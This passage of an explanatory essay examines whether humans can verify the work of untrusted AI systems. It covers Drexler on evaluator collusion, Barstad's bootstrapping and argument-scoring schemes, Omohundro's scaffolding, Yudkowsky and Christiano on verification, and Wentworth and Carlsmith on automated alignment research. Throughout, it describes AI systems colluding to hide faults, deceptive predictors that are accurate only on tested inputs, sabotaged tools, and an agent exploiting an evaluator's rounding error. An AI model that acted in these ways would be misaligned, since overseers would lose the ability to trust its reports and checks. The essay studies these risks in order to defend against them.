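| the systems do not all know how the whole arrangement works | they may have learned about such arrangements from the same training data |

Drexler considered a worst case like the one commenters raised with Christiano, in which systems cooperate without communicating. He replied that such systems would also deduce that some of the others were different from them and were meant to expose deception, so they would see that collusion was risky. This reply depends on the systems being different. If they were all copies of one model, a system that reasoned correctly would expect the others to be like itself.

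His two reports conflict on this point. The 2015 method makes every specialist from a copy of the same compressed learner, so anything hidden in that learner could end up in both the generators and the evaluators. The 2019 conditions require systems with different histories. People who wanted both kinds of protection would need several learners from separate sources.

Adding more related evaluators cannot remove a risk they all share. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a family of models shares an aim that would stop every member from reporting a certain fault. If they don't share such an aim, each evaluator independently has a 50 per cent chance of reporting it. Ten evaluators would all fail to report the fault about 10.1 per cent of the time, and a thousand would still all fail about 10 per cent of the time. Adding one evaluator from an unrelated source to either group, with an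 independent 50 per cent chance of reporting the fault, would cut the chance that it goes unreported to about 5 per cent.

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and sometimes from one another's outputs, so they are somewhat related. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to give the same wrong answers, even across companies. This is different from collusion, but it suggests that changing suppliers brings only part of the diversity Drexler wants.

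An honest evaluator also needs a way to show that it is right. If nine evaluators approve a bridge and one objects, the objector can offer as a certificate a load that would break the bridge, which people can test in the simulator. But an objection to the hospital plan might be as hard to judge as the plan itself, and a hostile evaluator could use false objections to block good plans.

Drexler argues against collusion from elementary game theory and reports no experiments that test his argument. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest that running many narrowly focused agents separately would make collusion harder, but they did not test this claim, and all their agents used the same model. The opposite view, that capable systems will inevitably collude, is no better established. Drexler quotes a later remark by Christiano that the argument for it relies on many unstated assumptions.

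People can avoid part of the problem by using ordinary software where it is good enough. If human programmers wrote the bridge simulator before the untrusted systems existed, it cannot be colluding with them. It may still contain faults that a generator could exploit, so the village would be wise to check the final design with a second simulator that the generators have never had access to.

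## Using checked tools to check more

A village with a reliable simulator can check bridges that nobody there could check by hand. Barstad hoped to repeat this kind of step many times. People would accept a few programs they can check themselves, use those to check harder ones, and continue until they could perhaps check a general AI system. *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* describes this as a possible positive feedback loop, in which people gain more and more capabilities they can rely on while the untrusted system becomes safer to deal with.

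For example, people could begin with a proof checker short enough to read. They could then ask the untrusted system for a program that searches other programs for faults, and later for one that turns formal specifications into plain language. Each tool would help them examine larger programs than before.

How much a new tool adds to the trusted base depends on how people use it. If a fault-finder reports that a program gives a wrong answer for 48,611, people can run the program on 48,611 and check the answer, so they don't need to trust the fault-finder. If it reports no faults, they have nothing to run, and the tool joins the trusted base if they accept its report in place of a check. The loop is safest when every tool supplies something that an older checker can confirm, such as a failing input or a proof.

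If people add ten such tools, one after another, with a 2 per cent chance each time of accepting a sabotaged one, the chance that they accept at least one is about 18 per cent. A tool sabotaged at the first stage could approve all the later ones. As a safeguard, Barstad would have human programmers write some of the versions he compares. When people change a program on an AI system's advice, he would also have them record what the program would have done without the change.

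For the last stage, Barstad suggested asking the untrusted system for the source code of an aligned general system, along with an argument that the code does what people asked. At first, nobody would read either. People would run the new system on separate, closed-off computers as part of a "council" of systems built by different methods, and check whether their answers agree. He saw this as an intermediate step, and thought people should read the code once they had done what they could to make reading it safer. He hoped, but had not calculated, that the plan's total risk would be well below 50 per cent.

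### Building safe systems on a scaffold

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already proposed a similar sequence in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013). He wanted to develop AI through a series of limited systems that people can prove safe. The early systems would model human values and forms of government, and would construct proofs that their more powerful and less restricted successors are safe. Omohundro compared this to the way ancient builders made stone arches, which are unstable when half-built. They built the arch on a wooden form, then removed the form.

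Omohundro's sequence starts with a system that people have already proved safe, while Barstad's starts with one they do not trust. This difference matters less if a small, reliable program checks every proof, because a proof's validity does not depend on which system found it. People could then discard the earlier system.

The safety proofs would still depend on how safety is defined. Suppose the definition limits what a system may do to other computers but not what it may ask people to do. Every successor could then have a valid proof of safety and still be free to persuade someone to act on its behalf. Omohundro acknowledged that formalising human strengths and virtues would require much further study.

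The first stage also needs trustworthy hardware and software. *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015), a later post on Omohundro's site, describes the world's computing infrastructure as buggy and insecure at every level, and calls for verified hardware, operating systems and networks. It predicts that intelligent systems will help build these once people have a trusted foundation for using them safely. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* went further, claiming that proving AI systems meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. If so, that guarantee depends on whether people can write the requirements down.

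### Arguments in small steps

Nobody can state "this system is aligned" as a theorem, so Barstad wanted a way to check arguments that are not formal proofs. He proposed breaking each argument into a network of small pieces. Each piece contains either an assumption or one step of reasoning, and one piece's conclusion can serve as an assumption in another. Anyone who accepts every piece has accepted the whole argument. Whoever produces the argument has to define the terms it uses and may have to fit each piece to one of a few templates. One template might be "*A* is a *B*; every *B* is a *C*; therefore *A* is a *C*", where the producer can choose only the names that replace *A*, *B* and *C*.

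People could not review a large network themselves. Barstad thought a single piece might take a person 30 to 60 minutes to review. At 45 minutes each, 10,000 pieces would take 7,500 hours, or almost four years of full-time work. Reviewers would also read text from a system that might be trying to manipulate them. He therefore wanted programs that predict how particular people would answer questions about a piece, such as whether the step follows and whether its terms are clear. A scoring rule would combine the predictions into a score for the whole argument.

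The rule must account for how the pieces connect. Suppose two lines of reasoning support the same conclusion, and each has three steps, each right with probability 0.9. One line alone is sound with probability 0.73. If the two are independent, at least one is sound with probability 0.93, but if they share a step, the probability falls to 0.87. For larger networks, Barstad suggested a simulation that repeatedly marks pieces right or wrong at random, according to their probabilities, and counts how often the pieces marked right support the conclusion.

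Some arguments may not break into pieces that a person can follow. Barstad replied that a producer could often argue indirectly. For a difficult theorem, for instance, it could write a program that proves theorems and then argue, in small steps, that the program works. He was cautiously optimistic about the method but did not think anyone should rely on it alone. No real example of these networks existed when he described them.

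### Testing a rule with contradictions

People test a scoring rule by asking producers for the best argument they can find for a claim and the best against it. If both score highly, at least one is misleading, and people should reject the rule. Barstad uses the term "wiggle room" for this freedom to make high-scoring arguments on both sides.

Suppose the village wants to know whether its footbridge is safe. The rule multiplies the predicted shares of reviewers who would agree with each step, and accepts any argument that scores at least 0.9.

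| Conclusion | Steps | Predicted agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is safe | A bridge is safe if it can hold everyone likely to be on it at once. That is at most five people, or 400 kilograms. The bridge held 500 kilograms in a test. | 96%, 97%, 99% | 0.92 |
| The bridge is not safe | A bridge is unsafe if something that could happen would make it collapse. A large enough flood would make this one collapse. | 95%, 98% | 0.93 |

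The rule accepts both arguments because each uses "safe" in a different sense and reviewers find either sense reasonable. The village could replace it with a rule that defines a bridge as safe if it can hold 400 kilograms in the worst flood expected in a century. The first argument would then need the further step that a bridge that held 500 kilograms in dry weather will hold 400 in such a flood. If only 40 per cent of reviewers would accept that step, its score drops to 0.38. If 30 per cent would agree that such a flood would destroy the bridge, the opposing argument scores 0.30.

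The contradiction is gone, but the village now has no answer until somebody supplies better evidence about floods. Barstad calls the range of questions that a rule can settle its "reach", and he expected that removing wiggle room would mean giving up some reach. He thought it possible that only subjects with very precise terms, such as mathematics and computer science, would allow rules with little wiggle room.

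### What the test misses

A rule can pass this test and still accept false conclusions. Suppose everyone believes a treatment protects timber from rot for 30 years, when it lasts only 10. An argument that the bridge will be sound in 20 years scores highly. An argument for the opposite has to include the step "the treatment will have failed by then", which hardly any reviewer would accept. Producers therefore find no high-scoring contradiction, however hard they look, and the village wrongly concludes that the bridge will be sound.

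Better predictions of human judgement do not help when that judgement is mistaken, because an accurate program predicts the mistaken answer. Yudkowsky made a related point in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2022. He wrote that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that perfectly learns what they approve of learns their errors too.

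Barstad largely agreed, and compared the problem to watching a magician. Magicians can fool almost anyone, but this becomes much harder if the audience supplies the ball and cup, allows only one hand and films everything from several angles. Scoring rules could likewise restrict the types of argument used, and give more weight to reviewers who are hard to convince of contradictory claims. Such restrictions should reduce errors that come from clever presentation, but they would not correct a false belief that every reviewer holds, which the village would discover only by inspecting some old treated timber.

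The test also depends on the producers' effort. A producer that wants people to accept a false claim can avoid writing the best argument against it. Barstad assumed that producers try to get the highest score on every request. When his imaginary friend asked how to ensure this, he left it as an exercise for the reader. People could reward rival producers for exposing contradictions, but if the rivals report none, people again have no way to check that report.

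### Who writes the rule and the predictions

People may not know how to write a good scoring rule, so Barstad would let AI systems propose rules as well. A dishonest system could easily avoid contradictions by writing a rule that accepts only the conclusions it favours. For example, a rule that accepts an argument only if it ends with "the bridge is safe" will never accept an argument that the bridge is unsafe.

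Barstad would therefore restrict the rules that systems may propose. The code would have to be short, the questions about each piece of an argument would come from a human-written list, and the part of the rule that scores a piece would not be given the whole argument's topic. He would then test the restrictions. If one permitted rule accepts an argument for a claim and another permitted rule accepts an argument against it, the restrictions are too loose. A rule that always favours "safe" and a rule that always favours "not safe" would each pass the first test, but together they would fail this one.

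A critic objected that a rule can be free of contradiction without rewarding truth, and asked why restrictions should help when the people who set them do not understand what they are doing. Barstad agreed that consistency is necessary but not sufficient. He argued from simplicity, expecting a rule that recognises sound judgement in general to be shorter than one that recognises it on all but a few chosen questions. He had reasoned the same way about the shortest program for the area of a square, and the argument has the same weakness here, because sound judgement may not follow any short general rule.

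The programs that predict human judgement need checking too. People can compare the predictions with what reviewers actually say, but testing predictions about AI-written arguments requires somebody to read those arguments, which the scheme was meant to avoid. Barstad proposed starting with arguments written by people, then moving on to AI-written ones that seemed harmless, such as steps in mathematics. The reviewers would work without internet access or close contact with the people running the AI system.

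These precautions don't guarantee that a predictor that is accurate on tested inputs will be accurate on untested ones. A dishonest predictor that can tell human writing from AI writing could be accurate on human writing and wrong on AI writing, like a chess program that plays well only when there are few enough pieces for people to check it. Barstad would use several predictors built on different principles and accept a prediction only when they agree. He wrote that perhaps half of his thinking on the subject was about how to verify a program on inputs that people are unwilling to test.

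### Whether people can check anything powerful enough

Even if people can reliably check small outputs, they might never be able to check one that makes the world safer. In MIRI's list, Yudkowsky argues that somebody must use an AI system for a "pivotal act", one strong enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example, which he does not recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems. If people cannot carry out such an act today, the system's plan must use facts they do not know, so they cannot work out everything the plan would do from their own knowledge. Yudkowsky concludes that no output is both powerful enough for a pivotal act and safe to use after a human check.

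Yudkowsky compares this to showing an air conditioner's design to somebody in the thirteenth century, who would not understand why cold air comes out. That person could, however, build the machine and feel the air. Trying something out is a good check if failure does little harm, and a proof checker can confirm a theorem that no person could have proved. Yudkowsky's conclusion is strongest for a single act in the outside world that people cannot rehearse. It assumes that such an act is necessary and that a check must cover all the act's effects.

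Christiano disputed both in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply from the same year. He wrote that in virtually every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. He also rejected the idea of a pivotal act, arguing that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research and showing convincingly how dangerous unaligned systems are. No single contribution would have to be decisive, so people could check many smaller ones. When a reader asked for examples of fields where checking is easier, Christiano answered that he thought this was true essentially all the time, but that he had personal experience of only a few fields.

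Even when checking work is much easier than producing it, the checks may not be reliable enough. Suppose AI systems write 1,000 research proposals, of which ten are sound. Reviewers who accept 90 per cent of the sound ones and 5 per cent of the rest will accept nine sound proposals and about 50 unsound ones, so only 15 per cent of what they accept is sound. If a second group with the same error rates then reviewed the accepted proposals, and its mistakes were independent of the first group's, this would rise to about 77 per cent. If both groups made the same mistakes, the second review would not change it.

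Christiano's claim also has to hold for a hostile producer, which would aim for the flaws reviewers miss. Most experience in research comes from working with colleagues who are not trying to do this. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to notice bad solutions before it is too late.

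Others in the debate looked for tasks where checking is harder than producing. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops by keeping to simple constructions, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program stops. People can make checking easier by accepting only programs in which every loop has a fixed limit, which moves some of the work onto the producer. Barstad's demand that programs be transparent does this too.

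### Judging research that people could not do

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks he and Christiano disagree about AI mostly because they disagree about how easy it is to check solutions. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he reports that if he assumes checking is generally easy, most of his other views about AI come to resemble Christiano's.

Wentworth (2023) argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that people who hand alignment research to an AI system become clients who know too little to judge the expert they have hired. The expert may deliver work that looks right but conceals its problems. The client and the expert may both wrongly believe they have understood each other. A well-meaning expert may also give up on a muddled request, do what seems most sensible, and guess the client's wishes wrongly. Only the first of these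 failures requires a deceptive expert, so giving the AI system better goals would not remove the problem.

A commenter replied that this argument proves too much, because people hand over intellectual work all the time and can often be confident that it was done correctly. Wentworth also responded to a separate claim, that if people cannot hand alignment research to an AI system then they cannot succeed at it themselves either. He wrote that people's expertise can grow, and that as they understand alignment better, they can judge more of the work and safely hand over more of it. His pessimism therefore depends on the present state of the field, and would weaken if researchers found precise ways to state what they want, as mathematicians and physicists have.

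*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* sums up Wentworth's and Yudkowsky's worry as "garbage in, garbage out". Its example is the 2021 argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano over how suddenly AI would advance. Many readers could not tell who was right, and AI-written research might likewise give them plenty of reasonable points and no way to decide between them. Yudkowsky asked a defender of automated research for one simple principle by which people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could get an AI system they can justifiably trust to report good ones. He did not want a large diagram with many complicated parts because its errors would be hard to find, an objection that could also be made against Barstad's scheme.

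A more hopeful answer is to start with the alignment research that is easiest to judge. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates work that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods from conceptual work, which rests on argument. He is more optimistic about automating the first kind, and thinks its results could then help automate the second. This is Barstad's loop applied to research instead of programs.

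Carlsmith takes some comfort in other sciences having similar difficulties. He notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that companies that want to automate valuable work will have to learn to evaluate it, and alignment researchers could use what they learn. But mistakes in other fields may matter less, and the solutions may arrive too late. One commenter added that developers can judge AI capabilities work by results such as revenue and can usually recover from a mistake, whereas judging alignment relies on fallible human opinion.

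All of these routes also need someone to decide what to ask for. Maxwell objected to Barstad that choosing the right specification is especially hard to hand to an unfriendly system. An untrusted system can give limited help by finding cases where two proposed specifications give different results, so that people can choose between them. But it may leave out the cases that matter most, and no certificate can show that a specification includes everything people care about. Another participant in the debate observed that even for a piece of an ordinary app, formally specifying what the code should do can take as much work as writing it.

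### Automated research in 2026

Two studies from 2026 bear on Carlsmith's distinction. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had automated researchers mitigate ten alignment failures, each with a measurable target, so people can judge an attempt largely by measuring the result. In July, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents open questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

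The contrast suggests that AI systems are easier to use for research when success has a clear measure, and that competent engineering does not ensure a good answer to an open question. It does not settle the dispute, because Kirgis and colleagues examined only two cases, and the two studies differ in much more than whether the goal was measurable. An agent can also reach a target without fixing the underlying failure, just as AlphaEvolve exploited a rounding error in its evaluator.

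The rejections can support either side. They show that experts can reject AI-written research they find inadequate, as Christiano would expect. But these experts had already worked on the same questions, so they were much better informed than Wentworth's client. We also can't tell from two rejections how often experts would accept flawed work that looks convincing. To measure that, researchers could give reviewers a mix of sound alignment research and research with deliberately hidden flaws, without telling them which is which, and count how many of the flawed pieces they accept.
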